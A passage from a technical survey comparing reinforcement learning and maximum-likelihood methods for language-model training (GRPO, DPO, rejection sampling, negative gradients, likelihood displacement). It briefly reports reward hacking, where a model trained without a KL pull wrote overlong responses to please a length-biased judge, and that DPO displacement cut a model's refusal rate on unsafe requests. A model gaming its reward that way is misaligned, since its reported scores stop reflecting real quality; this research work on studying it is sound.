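The amount of practice a model gets also matters. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, trained small language models from scratch on a puzzle game. A key usually opens a chest, but sometimes the lock has changed and only another tool works. After two failures, switching tools is the better choice. The researchers wrote the training games themselves, so they could set how often the games showed a switch at that point, from once in 23 decisions to once in 23,000. They then trained the models with GRPO.

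Most of the 210 runs learned to switch for all nine test rules (53 runs) or for none (138), and the other 19 learned to switch for some. When the switch appeared in the training games once in 23 decisions, 21 of 30 runs learned to switch for most of the rules. At roughly once in 115, 10 of 30 did, and at once in 232 or rarer, none of 90 did. In the failed runs at those rarest levels, training cut the already small probability of switching by a quarter to a half. The key usually works, so training kept reinforcing the common action at the expense of the rare one.

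Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues could predict success from the starting model. GRPO learns the switch only from groups in which at least one attempt switches and wins. They used the starting model's success rate per attempt to calculate the chance that a group contains such an attempt, then added up these chances over the run to get the expected number of successful groups. Runs with about 35 expected successful groups had even odds of learning the switch, while those with 10 had odds of about one in ten and those with 80 had nine in ten. The threshold of 35 is specific to this game and training set-up. But the expected count, unlike the starting probability alone, explains why 15 of 20 runs with four to eight times the training budget learned the switch when none of the 90 runs had. Whether a peak was rare or unsampled therefore depended on the training budget.

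Shared parameters mattered here, as they do for length. In one run, the model never tried switching tools under one of the rules during training, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points. It had learned from the other rules to try the alternative when the default tool fails. Such transfer would not occur in a task where every prompt has its own unrelated best response.

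When a model never produces a successful response, negative gradients can destabilize training. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) tested several methods on a graph-search task that the starting model never solved. All of them failed, including some designed for zero-reward settings. With a weak KL penalty, one method produced negative gradients so large that the model began repeating a single character. Starting with a stronger penalty and gradually relaxing it kept training stable, but the success rate stayed at zero.

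### A direct comparison with maximum likelihood

Neither the quote task nor the puzzle game included a maximum-likelihood method, so they show when reinforcement learning works but not when it works better than maximum likelihood. Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, compared the two on synthetic counting problems with single-integer answers. Chaudhry trained one group of models with GRPO and the other with rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which samples answers from the starting model, keeps the correct ones and trains on them by maximum likelihood. Both groups started from Qwen3-4B-Base and used the same prompts and answer checker. For each set of training prompts, Chaudhry chose the best of nine configurations for rejection-sampling fine-tuning but used a single recipe for GRPO.

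Chaudhry sampled eight answers to each problem from the starting model and classed the problem as easy if at least six were correct and hard if at most one was. The table shows accuracy when the model always picks its most likely next token, with ranges over three sets of training prompts.

| Test problems | Starting model | Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 92.0% | 92–97% | 92–97% |
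| Hard | 29.0% | 23.3–29.7% | 40.7–58.0% |

This is good support for the conditional claim on a task with no end point for training to push the model towards. The hard problems were rare-peak cases, where the starting model could sample correct answers but seldom did. With 64 attempts per problem, it solved 98% of a mixed set of 100. GRPO made single attempts more reliable without increasing the share of problems the model could solve in 64 attempts.

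However, the easy problems, like Mode Length, could not have shown a large advantage for GRPO, because a model that starts at 92% can gain at most eight percentage points. The maximum-likelihood method also had an unbalanced dataset. About a third of the prompts in the mixed set were hard, but they supplied only 595 of the 7,961 correct answers the method trained on, because the starting model rarely solved them.

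Unlike rejection-sampling fine-tuning, GRPO learns from wrong answers through a negative gradient and trains on fresh samples. To estimate the effect of fresh samples, Chaudhry ran three rounds of fine-tuning, drawing new samples from the updated model for the second and third. This recovered 3.2 points of a 10.9-point gap in overall accuracy. The remaining 7.7 points could come from learning from wrong answers, but GRPO also drew new samples at each of its 300 steps, so more frequent sampling could explain some of them.

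## Preference datasets judged by reward models

General instruction-following has no exact scoring rule like those for the length and counting tasks, so Tajwar and colleagues used large reward models in place of human judges. DPO clearly beat Pref-FT on both datasets. This result is consistent with the claim that the advantage of mode-seeking training depends on where high-reward responses sit under the reference model. It doesn't test that claim, because the experiments neither moved the reward peak nor measured how often the reference model reached it.

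### DPO against Pref-FT

The smaller experiment used AlpacaFarm, a benchmark for methods that learn from human feedback. The reference policy, Pythia-1.4B, generated two responses to each prompt. AlpacaFarm's reward model chose the preferred one and later scored the trained models. The larger experiment used UltraFeedback, whose responses come from several models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Its reference policy was a Mistral-7B model fine-tuned on GPT-3.5 conversations, and the judge was UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter reward model.

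In both experiments, DPO raised the average reward much further above the reference policy's than Pref-FT did. This is unsurprising on AlpacaFarm, where both responses in each pair came from the reference policy, so Pref-FT could at most double the probability of any response. That limit doesn't apply to UltraFeedback, whose winners include GPT-4 answers that Mistral-7B would seldom write. Pref-FT therefore had better examples to copy, but DPO still achieved a higher reward. One likely reason, as in Skew Length, is that Pref-FT only imitates the typical winner.

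On AlpacaFarm, on-policy RWR and REINFORCE also reached higher rewards when they trained only on samples from the latest policy. Tajwar and colleagues cite earlier results on the benchmark in which supervised methods that condition on the preference labels did no better than ordinary fine-tuning. Methods that sample from the current policy, such as ReST and Quark, did better, and PPO and offline DPO did best. This ranking is evidence for the general claim about fresh samples and negative gradients, but not for the condition about where the peak lies.

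### What a preference for long answers implies

Tajwar and colleagues place real preference data in the rare-peak case because of response length. They cite *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal et al., 2023), which reports that preference labels usually favour much longer responses. They argue that if the best responses are longer than those people typically write, the reward peaks away from human data and therefore away from any reference policy.

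This argument gives the direction of the peak but not its distance. Suppose a model's response lengths follow a bell curve with a mean of 200 tokens and a standard deviation of 60. The table shows how often the model reaches three possible ideal lengths.

| Ideal length | Share of responses at least that long |
|---|---|
| 300 tokens | 5% |
| 400 tokens | about 1 in 2,300 |
| 500 tokens | about 1 in 3.5 million |

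If the ideal length is 300 tokens, 16 samples include a long enough response a little over half the time, which is close to the overlap case. An ideal of 400 is a rare-peak case, and an ideal of 500 is an unsampled case for most developers. The longer response would win most pairs under all three ideals, so we can't tell from the labels alone which case applies. Length is only one part of quality, and a model that often writes long answers may still rarely write good ones.

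A bias towards length could explain DPO's lead in another way. "Longer is better" is a one-sided rule like the one in Min Length, where DPO went far beyond its training examples. If the reward model that scores the results has the same bias, DPO can gain reward just by writing more. Both experiments were scored only by reward models, so the scores don't show whether people would have preferred the longer answers.

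Comparing AlpacaFarm with UltraFeedback doesn't help locate the peak either, because the two experiments differ in model size, data and judge. A real test would keep the prompts and judge fixed and use several reference policies that produce top-scoring responses at different rates.

Tajwar and colleagues cite one study of real data as an overlap case. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2024) compared supervised and contrastive training on responses written by language models. According to Tajwar and colleagues, the methods performed similarly when the same model wrote and judged the responses, because the responses it rated highest were then common in the data.

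That overlap is between the reward peak and the data, not the reference policy. If a strong model both writes and judges the training responses, a weaker model can do well by imitating them even if it rarely wrote such responses before training. The tie is therefore weak support for the claim about the reference policy, and the study was not designed to vary coverage.

### Preferred responses can become less likely

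DPO widens the log-likelihood gap between preferred and rejected responses, but it can make both less likely in the process. Tajwar and colleagues tracked the log-likelihoods of held-out pairs during training.

| Dataset and method | Preferred response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, DPO | falls | falls |
| AlpacaFarm, Pref-FT | rises | rises |
| UltraFeedback, DPO | rises | falls |
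| UltraFeedback, Pref-FT | rises | rises |

Pref-FT raised the likelihood of the rejected responses although it never trained on them, so the gap between chosen and rejected responses stayed small. The researchers attribute the difference between the two DPO runs to the data and model size. UltraFeedback often pairs a GPT-4 answer with a GPT-3.5 answer, and a 7-billion-parameter model has enough capacity to make one more likely and the other less likely. The number of prompts may matter too, as it did in the bandit experiment. The two language-model runs differ in too many ways to separate these causes.

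Training can improve a policy while making the preferred responses less likely. Their average log-likelihood is highest when the model matches their distribution exactly, and Pref-FT stops there. A method that moves the policy beyond the typical preferred response must end with a lower average. In the earlier example with bad, fair and best responses, training with IPO lowers the preferred responses' average log-likelihood from −0.59 to −2.40, while the average reward rises from 0.11 to 1.09.

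The order of training matters for the same reason. If a developer first fine-tunes the model until it matches the preferred responses, any later change can only lower their average log-likelihood. Tajwar and colleagues credit this point to a 2024 follow-up to the DPO paper, but note that the condition doesn't hold when both responses come from the reference policy. The outcome therefore depends on which responses gain the probability that the preferred ones lose.

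### The squeezing effect

Lowering the probability of one response can also lower the probability of other responses that do not appear in training. The example here has four responses with independent logits and probabilities of 0.60, 0.30, 0.09 and 0.01. A negative gradient on one response lowers its logit and raises each other response's logit in proportion to that other response's current probability. The table shows how each log-probability changes per unit of learning rate.

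| Current probability | Pushing down the 0.01 response | Pushing down the 0.60 response |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | +0.15 | −0.26 |
| 0.30 | −0.15 | +0.44 |
| 0.09 | −0.36 | +0.23 |
| 0.01 | −1.44 | +0.15 |

Pushing down the most common response raises the probability of all the others, but pushing down the rarest raises only that of the most common one, by 0.091 per unit of learning rate. Of that gain, 0.014 comes from the rarest response and the rest from the two in between.

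Ren and Sutherland (2024) named this the squeezing effect in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*. They use it to explain why running offline DPO for too long makes even the preferred responses less likely. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) also links the effect to models repeating the same phrases. In models that process images and text, *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) traces the problem to "easy negatives", rejected responses that the model already ranks well below the preferred ones. The DPO loss on these pairs is small, but the weight DPO gives them may not shrink enough to stop training from making the rejected responses even less likely.

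This effect does not occur with a single pair of responses that have independent logits. If the preferred and rejected responses are two options in the same list, the update raises the preferred response's logit and lowers the rejected one's by the same amount. The effects on all other logits cancel, so the preferred response always gains probability. But language models generate text token by token. Once two responses diverge, their later tokens follow different prefixes, so the upward push on the preferred tokens no longer offsets the side effects of the downward push on the rejected ones. Shared parameters can then carry the change over to other responses, including the preferred one.

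The squeezing effect gives one reason to combine negative gradients with fresh samples. A response just sampled from the current policy is usually fairly likely under that policy, so lowering its probability tends to spread probability more widely. Lowering the probability of responses in a fixed dataset that the policy has nearly stopped producing instead concentrates probability on the responses that are already most common, and the best response can lose probability if it is rare.

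The downward push also does not fade by itself. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *As Simple as Fine-tuning* that the log-likelihood gradient on a token's logit has size 1 − π, where π is the token's probability. The gradient therefore shrinks as training raises π towards 1 and grows as training lowers π towards 0. DPO restrains the downward push by shrinking the weight on each pair.

The decline in DPO's weight does little to restrain training when the two responses are nearly identical, which is common in mathematics. Mao and colleagues give an example where two solutions differ in one digit, and the model gives the correct digit a probability of 0.8 and the wrong one 0.05. If the reference policy gives the two digits equal probability and β = 0.1, DPO's weight is still 0.43, barely below its initial 0.5, although the correct digit is already 16 times as likely as the wrong one.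 The weight falls to 0.05 only when the correct digit is about 6 trillion times as likely. Since the correct digit's probability can't rise above 1, nearly all of that change has to come from lowering the wrong digit's probability.

The BNF (bidirectional negative feedback) loss pushes a rejected token down less strongly as the token's probability falls below its value under the reference policy. Gemma-2-9B had an Elo rating of 1186 on the Wild-Bench chat benchmark when trained with BNF, compared with 1181 when trained with DPO. BNF also lowered reasoning scores less than DPO did across the models tested. Chat training may therefore benefit from a negative gradient without needing it to stay strong as rejected tokens become unlikely.

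### Likelihood displacement

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) studied where the lost probability goes. It uses the term likelihood displacement for training that lowers the preference loss but makes the preferred responses less likely on average. It calls the displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the preferred ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

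Their simplest experiment removed most of the possible causes. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model used a single token to say whether it agreed. The researchers first fine-tuned each model on the preferred tokens, then ran DPO on one randomly chosen prompt. The table shows the largest drop in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

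| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred token | Notable tokens with the opposite meaning that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | none |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | none |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | none |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | No, Never |

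When the two tokens had opposite meanings, the probability mostly went to spelling variants of the preferred token, such as a lower-case "yes". When their meanings were similar, it often went to the opposite answer. Experiments with IPO, or without the initial fine-tuning, gave similar results.

DPO can raise the logit of a token that is neither preferred nor rejected, because of how a model computes logits. Each token has a vector, and its logit is the inner product of that vector with the model's internal representation of the text so far. DPO moves this representation in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. Suppose, for illustration, that one coordinate encodes disagreement and another encodes emphasis, with No at (1, 0), Never at (1.5, 1) and Yes at (−1, 0). If No is preferred to Never, a step of (−0.5, −1) changes the logit of Never by −1.75, No by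 −0.5 and Yes by +0.5. This raises No relative to Never, as the loss requires, but it also raises Yes relative to both.

These results show that neither limited capacity nor multiple prompts is a necessary cause, although Tajwar and colleagues had proposed both. The two papers agree, however, that similarity between the responses matters. This is consistent with Lemma 6.2, which guarantees a gain for the preferred response only when the gradients of the two responses don't point in similar directions.

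For longer responses, Razin and colleagues measure similarity with a score called CHES (centred hidden embedding similarity). Let S_w be the sum of the model's internal representations over all token positions in the preferred response, and S_l the same sum for the rejected one. The score is

CHES = ⟨S_w, S_l⟩ − ‖S_w‖²

When the score is higher, the model represents the two responses more similarly, and the preferred response is more likely to lose probability. On UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm, the score identified the pairs that contributed most to this displacement, while measures based on shared tokens did not.

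Displacement can also undo safety training. Razin and colleagues used preference pairs to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests. Its refusal rate on the SORRY-Bench test fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, because probability moved from the preferred refusals to responses that complied. Removing the pairs with high CHES scores prevented this more effectively than adding a maximum-likelihood term on the preferred responses.

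Both experiments are close to the overlap case. The models gave the preferred token a probability of at least 0.65 before DPO, and Llama-3 already refused most unsafe requests. According to the conditional claim, negative gradients may be unnecessary when good responses are common. Here, a negative gradient was actually harmful, making a model worse at something it already did well.

### Pairs that the reference policy ranks the wrong way round

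DPO has a different problem when the reference policy gives the preferred response a much lower probability than the rejected one. Write Δ for log π(y_w) − log π(y_l) under the current policy and Δ_ref for the same quantity under the reference policy. In these terms, DPO's weight on the pair, which always starts at 0.5, is

σ(−β · (Δ − Δ_ref))

Suppose Δ_ref is −50, so the rejected response is e⁵⁰ times as likely as the preferred one under the reference model, and β is 0.1. By the time the policy considers the two equally likely, the weight has fallen to σ(−5), or about 0.007. If the speed of the change depends only on this weight, reaching that point takes about 15 times as many steps as it would if the weight stayed at its initial value, and more than 90% of those steps cover the second half of the distance.

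Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) call this premature satisfaction in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*. Chen and colleagues (2024) had already addressed the underlying mismatch in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*. The DPO loss compares the policy with the reference policy, so it can fall while the policy still makes the rejected response more likely than the preferred one. However, the model generates text using only its own probabilities, not the reference policy's.

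Such pairs are common. Yuan and colleagues measured Δ_ref on the UltraFeedback training data for three versions of Llama-3-8B. The best version had already been trained with SimPO, a contrastive method that uses no reference policy, yet it still gave the rejected response the higher likelihood in about 45% of pairs.

Response length alone can make Δ_ref negative, so this figure doesn't mean that 45% of the dataset is in the rare-peak case. The likelihood of a whole response falls with every token, so long responses are nearly always less likely than short ones. At an average of 0.5 nats (natural-log units) per token, a 250-token answer has a log-probability of −125 and a 150-token answer has one of −75. If people prefer the longer answer, Δ_ref is −50, whatever the answer's quality. A model can still reach the reward peak often by writing good long answers, even though each one is extremely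 unlikely.

It is also debatable whether DPO stops too early. When Δ − Δ_ref is 50 and β is 0.1, the policy implies a reward difference of 5, which means the preferred response would win 99.3% of comparisons. If people would choose it only 95% of the time, the reward difference is about 3, and the best policy under the KL penalty still makes the rejected response about e²⁰ times as likely as the preferred one. In that case, DPO stops where its objective requires, and stopping there is premature only if the developer wants the policy to rank the pair correctly regardless of the penalty.

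As a remedy, Yuan and colleagues propose HyPO (hybrid DPO), which replaces Δ_ref with max(0, Δ_ref). Pairs that the reference policy ranks correctly keep their usual DPO weight. For the pair with Δ_ref = −50, the initial weight rises from 0.5 to 0.993, and it falls only to 0.5 by the time the two responses become equally likely.

With the same starting model and settings, HyPO ranked 60.4% of evaluation pairs correctly and DPO 55.9%. A GPT-4 judge also preferred HyPO's answers, by 55.9% to 44.1%. Both trained models beat the starting model in chat comparisons but still ranked about 40% of pairs wrongly, so ranking accuracy is only loosely connected to the quality of a model's answers.

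HyPO's main result, an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO, also reflects two other changes, a better reference policy and an extra margin that the policy has to reach. On the Llama-3 models, HyPO scored an average of 8.9 percentage points higher than DPO with these changes and 4.7 points higher without them. HyPO also pushes harder than DPO on mislabelled pairs, including those that the reference policy ranked correctly.

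*Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) proposes penalizing a third response, which the reference policy produces by always choosing its most likely next token. The penalty applies only while the current policy still gives the rejected response a higher likelihood than the preferred one. This could counter the squeezing effect, which shifts probability toward responses that are already likely. It could also do harm in the overlap case, where the reference policy's usual answer may be good.

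### KL direction and a maximum-likelihood method that won

In *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, He, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested the direction of a KL penalty on a preference task. They trained Qwen2-7B to write helpful dialogue, using a version of PPO with two penalties, one that keeps the policy π near the starting model and one that keeps each update near the latest policy, π_t. They changed only the direction of the second penalty. Over three runs each, the forward version, KL(π_t‖π), learned more steadily than the reverse version, KL(π‖π_t), but ended with a lower reward.

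Making a rare response much more likely incurs a smaller forward penalty than reverse penalty. If a response's probability rises from 0.001 to 0.1 and the rest of the distribution is scaled down proportionally, the reverse penalty is 0.37 and the forward penalty is 0.10. This counts against He and colleagues' conclusion that the forward penalty makes the policy too cautious to discover high-reward responses.

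The way they applied the penalty may have affected the result. They describe adding the term (π_t/π) · log(π_t/π) to the penalty for each sampled token. If a token's probability has risen from 0.10 to 0.11, this term is −0.087, so the token receives a bonus for moving away from π_t. Under the reverse penalty, the same token is penalized by 0.095. Averaged over samples, the forward term equals KL(π_t‖π), but a policy gradient that treats it as a fixed reward does not follow the gradient of that divergence. The ablation is therefore weak evidence about KL direction, and it concerns a penalty, not the divergence between the policy and its final target.

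The same paper has a more informative comparison. Its main method, DAR (dual-regularized advantage regression), samples from the current policy and trains by weighted maximum likelihood, with no negative gradient. The table shows how often a GPT-4-Turbo judge preferred each trained Qwen2-7B model to its starting model, averaged over summarisation, helpfulness and harmlessness.

| Method | Fresh samples | Negative gradient | Average win rate |
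|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | no | yes | 75.5% |
| PPO | yes | yes | 78.8% |
| Online DPO | yes | yes | 83.6% |
| GRPO | yes | yes | 85.2% |
| DAR | yes | no | 92.4% |

Most of DAR's lead over GRPO comes from summarisation, where DAR won 98.3% of comparisons and GRPO won 83.0%. On harmlessness they were nearly tied, at 85.8% and 85.5%. Still, these results show that a method with fresh samples can do well on these tasks without a negative gradient.

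DAR's weights are much more selective than Pref-FT's. Each response's weight grows exponentially with its advantage, up to a cap of 20. Ignoring the small correction for distance from the starting model, a response 0.15 standard deviations above average reaches the cap, while one equally far below average has a weight of 0.05. In effect, DAR copies above-average responses, ignores the rest and then draws new samples. When He and colleagues removed the pull towards the starting model, the trained model wrote unnecessarily long responses, and 8% of them had no proper ending. This kind of reward hacking is to be expected when the judge favours length.

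They also trained a policy-gradient version, DAO (direct alignment optimization), with the same objective. DAR minimises forward KL to the best policy under that objective, while DAO minimises reverse KL to it, so comparing them comes closer to isolating the effect of the divergence than the penalty experiment does. DAR trained stably and ended with a higher reward than DAO, whose reward collapsed during training. DAO used the settings chosen for DAR but without the cap on the weights, so tuning it separately might have prevented the collapse.

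## Reasoning tasks with checkable answers

Mathematics problems and logic puzzles make it easy to measure where the reward peak lies. A program compares the model's final answer with the known solution and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The reward peak therefore consists of all correct responses, and its probability under the reference policy is the share of that policy's attempts that succeed. Researchers call training on such rewards reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It uses no learned reward model, so reward model errors can't explain the results.

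### Correct answers, wrong answers or both

*Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test. To find out why some surprising findings about reinforcement learning held only in some experiments, the researchers sorted combinations of model and task by their pass@k before training. Qwen2.5-7B can already solve many mathematics problems, but both it and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct almost always fail on SynLogic, a collection of synthetic logic puzzles.

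They trained three versions of each model for 300 steps using DAPO, a refinement of GRPO. One version learned from all sampled answers, one from only the correct answers, and one from only the wrong answers. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Model and test | Before training | All answers | Correct only | Wrong only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 40.8 | 71.0 | 70.3 | 68.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SynLogic | 1.5 | 42.6 | 24.8 | 1.5 |
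| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH500 | 32.5 | 38.6 | 35.7 | 36.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SynLogic | 0.8 | 21.0 | 13.0 | 0.0 |

Training Qwen on wrong answers as well as correct ones, rather than on correct ones alone, raised its score by 0.7 points on MATH500, where correct answers were common, and by 17.8 points on SynLogic, where they were rare. For Llama, the differences were 2.9 and 8.0 points. The conditional claim predicts this pattern. MATH500 is also a better example of the overlap case than the easy counting problems, because Qwen had plenty of room to improve on MATH500, while the counting problems started at 92%. Training on correct answers alone achieved 98% of the full gain on MATH500, compared with 57% on SynLogic.

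Training on wrong answers alone didn't improve the models on SynLogic, although it worked nearly as well as the full method on MATH500. So when correct answers are rare, a negative gradient helps when added to correct examples but can't replace them.

The results on other logic tests are less regular. On the operation puzzles of KOR-Bench, a set of reasoning tests based on unfamiliar rules, Llama started at 60.4%, and training on wrong answers as well as correct ones scored 6.8 points higher than training on correct answers alone. On the benchmark's logic puzzles, Llama started at 28.8% and including wrong answers made no difference. These tests measure transfer, because Wu and colleagues trained the models only on the easier SynLogic puzzles. How much a model learns depends on its success rate on the training problems, which may differ greatly from its success rate on the test.

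The experiment has other limits. All three versions used fresh samples, so the experiment tests the negative gradient but not on-policy sampling. For the same reason, training on correct answers was a stronger method here than Pref-FT on a fixed dataset. The mathematics and puzzle runs differed in training set as well as success rate, and two models are a small sample. Qwen may also have been trained on MATH500 problems before the experiment. Given the first 60% of a problem's text, it completed the rest word for word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for Llama.

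### Two objectives that agree on average

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) introduced the idea of training only on wrong answers and reported that it often matched PPO and GRPO. The paper presents learning from correct answers and learning from wrong answers as two distinct kinds of training, but their objectives have the same gradient. The first maximises the total probability of correct answers and the second minimises the total probability of wrong ones. These probabilities sum to one, so the two objectives differ only by a constant.

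Any difference between them must therefore come from how training estimates and applies the gradient. Zhu and colleagues average the loss over the tokens of each response, clip large changes and make several updates per batch. Sampling noise also matters and can explain why training on wrong answers alone fails on SynLogic.

Suppose responses have independent logits and each full response is very unlikely, as is typical of long solutions. Let p be the success rate, meaning the total probability of correct responses. The variance of an update from one sample is roughly proportional to p when training uses only correct answers, and to 1 − p when it uses only wrong ones. At a success rate of 41%, training on only wrong answers therefore needs about 1.4 times as many samples as training on only correct ones for an equally precise update. At 1%, it needs 99 times as many.

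The token-level gradient leads to the same conclusion. As with whole responses, lowering the logit of a wrong token mainly raises the probability of alternatives that are already likely. If the right continuation is rare, most of those alternatives are also wrong.

Noise doesn't explain why adding wrong answers to correct ones helped so much on SynLogic, though. Under the same assumptions, subtracting the average reward, which gives wrong answers a negative weight, multiplies the variance of correct-only training by 1 − p. That is a 41% reduction when p is 0.41 but only 1% when p is 0.01. If negative gradients help by reducing variance, as Tajwar and colleagues conjecture, the benefit should be largest where correct answers are common, but Wu and colleagues found the opposite.

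### Accuracy and diversity

Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 mathematics problems and tested it with up to 256 attempts per problem.

| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Correct only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
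| Both, with correct answers weighted by 0.1 | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

On MATH, where the model started at 63%, the methods are within 2.5 points of each other for a single attempt. This is another overlap case in which correct-only training does nearly as well. However, it loses 5.7 points at 256 attempts, so some problems the model could occasionally solve are now practically out of reach. The larger gap on AIME, 46.7% versus 53.3%, is a difference of two problems out of 30.

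Sampling noise can also cause this loss of diversity. Among equally good answers, correct-only training raises the probability of those that happened to appear in the batch and lowers the probability of the rest, so small early differences can grow. Wrong-only training doesn't favour any particular correct answer. In the experiments, the model's entropy, a measure of how varied its choices are, fell quickly with correct-only training and stayed near its original level with wrong-only training.

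Results from a second model, Qwen3-4B, don't fit the simple version of the claim. The model can reason at length in a "thinking" mode, but Zhu and colleagues trained it with that mode off. GRPO and wrong-only training both raised its accuracy on MATH to about 94%, roughly the level of the thinking mode, while correct-only training didn't improve it. One possible explanation is that short correct answers were already common, while the longer reasoning that makes the model reliable was rare. Since both get a reward of 1, correct-only training would have mostly reinforced the style the model already used. A model with a high success rate may therefore still have a rare strategy that would work better.

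Zhu and colleagues also found that performance declined noticeably after hundreds of steps of wrong-only training, whereas the weighted version remained stable. They used only Qwen models, which are unusually strong at mathematics.

Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) tested three models in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* and concluded that the earlier finding holds for only some of them. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training on only correct or only wrong answers improved the training reward, but training on both improved it more. Wrong-only training matched DAPO at pass@32. On Qwen3-8B-Base, wrong-only training made no steady progress and eventually produced garbled text, while correct-only training taught the model to guess answers without working through the problem. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was fine-tuned on a stronger model's reasoning,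 training on only one kind of answer reduced performance.

The relative weight of correct and wrong answers also mattered. When Tang and colleagues varied the weights on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, validation results were best when correct answers had half the weight of wrong ones. Doubling one weight had much the same effect as halving the other.

*Dissecting Long Reasoning Models* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reached a different conclusion about the same DeepSeek model. The model scored 55.3% on AIME 2024 before training, 54.4% after training on all answers, 54.9% after training on wrong answers only and 49.2% after training on correct answers only. On four tests outside the training domain, its average rose from 59.8% to 64.7% with either all-answer or wrong-only training, and to 61.3% with correct-only training. Since wrong-only training did no harm here, its effect on a given model must depend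 on the training recipe.

Correct-only training improved the model's AIME score under the training conditions, but the skill transferred poorly to longer answers. Mu and colleagues limited answers to 8,192 tokens during training and allowed 32,768 in the main test. The score dropped in the main test, which seems to contradict the claim because the model already solved more than half of the problems. With the shorter limit in the test as well, correct-only training raised the score from 39.3% to 47.9%, and training on all answers raised it to 51.7%.

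### How far correct answers alone can go

*A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) gives the strongest evidence that training on wrong answers may matter little. It compares GRPO with RAFT++, a form of rejection-sampling fine-tuning that uses fresh samples and PPO's clipping and trains only on correct answers. The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks.

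| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT, without clipping | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| REINFORCE | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |

GRPO's lead over RAFT++ is only 0.2 points for Qwen and 0.8 for Llama, and it isn't larger on harder benchmarks. Llama solved 5.5% of the OlympiadBench problems before training, and GRPO ended half a point ahead there. On the easier MATH500, where Llama started at 26.3%, GRPO ended 1.8 points ahead. A low starting rate on a test is therefore not enough to make wrong answers useful for training. However, these starting rates were measured on the tests, not on the training problems, which ranged from school exercises to olympiad problems.

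Using a negative gradient can be worse than not using one if wrong answers are weighted badly. REINFORCE trains on wrong answers and RAFT++ does not, yet REINFORCE did worse on both models. It gives every wrong answer a weight of −1, without subtracting the average reward of the other answers to the same problem.

When each method improved may explain the different results on SynLogic. RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO at first, but its progress slowed after about 100 iterations and GRPO overtook it. By then its entropy had fallen quickly, leaving little variety in the samples it could learn from. When Xiong and colleagues raised the upper clipping limit on the Llama model, entropy stayed higher and RAFT++ improved in the later stages, even though it still did not train on wrong answers.

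This suggests that wrong answers help partly by keeping the model exploring for longer. Exploration matters more when the model has more to improve. Qwen had to improve from 1.5% to 42.6% on SynLogic, and a method that stops exploring halfway would end up at about the accuracy that correct-only training reached. Wu and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but it fits both sets of results better than the idea that a negative gradient speeds up the first steps.

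### Rare solutions that GRPO misses

Mode-seeking methods do not always help a model reach rare correct answers, such as those it finds only once in hundreds of attempts. In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He, Fried and Welleck (2025) used GRPO to train a model to write mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Training clearly improved pass@1 to pass@16, but at several hundred attempts the trained model solved fewer theorems than the original one.

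Pass@N depends mainly on problems with a success rate near 1/N. If a problem has a success rate of 1/512, raising that rate by 20% increases pass@512 from 63% to 70% but barely changes pass@1. For a problem the model solves half the time, the same increase has no visible effect on pass@512. To improve pass@N at large N, training therefore has to raise the success rate on problems the model rarely solves.

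He et al. ranked the sampled proofs of each theorem by their probability under the original model and checked which correct ones had become more likely after training. GRPO usually raised the probability of the most likely correct proofs, but almost never that of the least likely ones. They attribute this to the optimiser, arguing that GRPO's loss doesn't favour common proofs.

The earlier gradient calculations suggest a simpler cause, which is that the average push on a response is proportional to its current probability. The number of samples also matters. He et al. drew 32 proofs per theorem and went through the training set once, so a theorem with a success rate of 1/512 had only a 6% chance of yielding even one correct proof.

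Their remedy is to reduce the reward of correct proofs that are already likely. With a group of G samples, a correct proof receives

1 − 0.25 · (G − rank)/G

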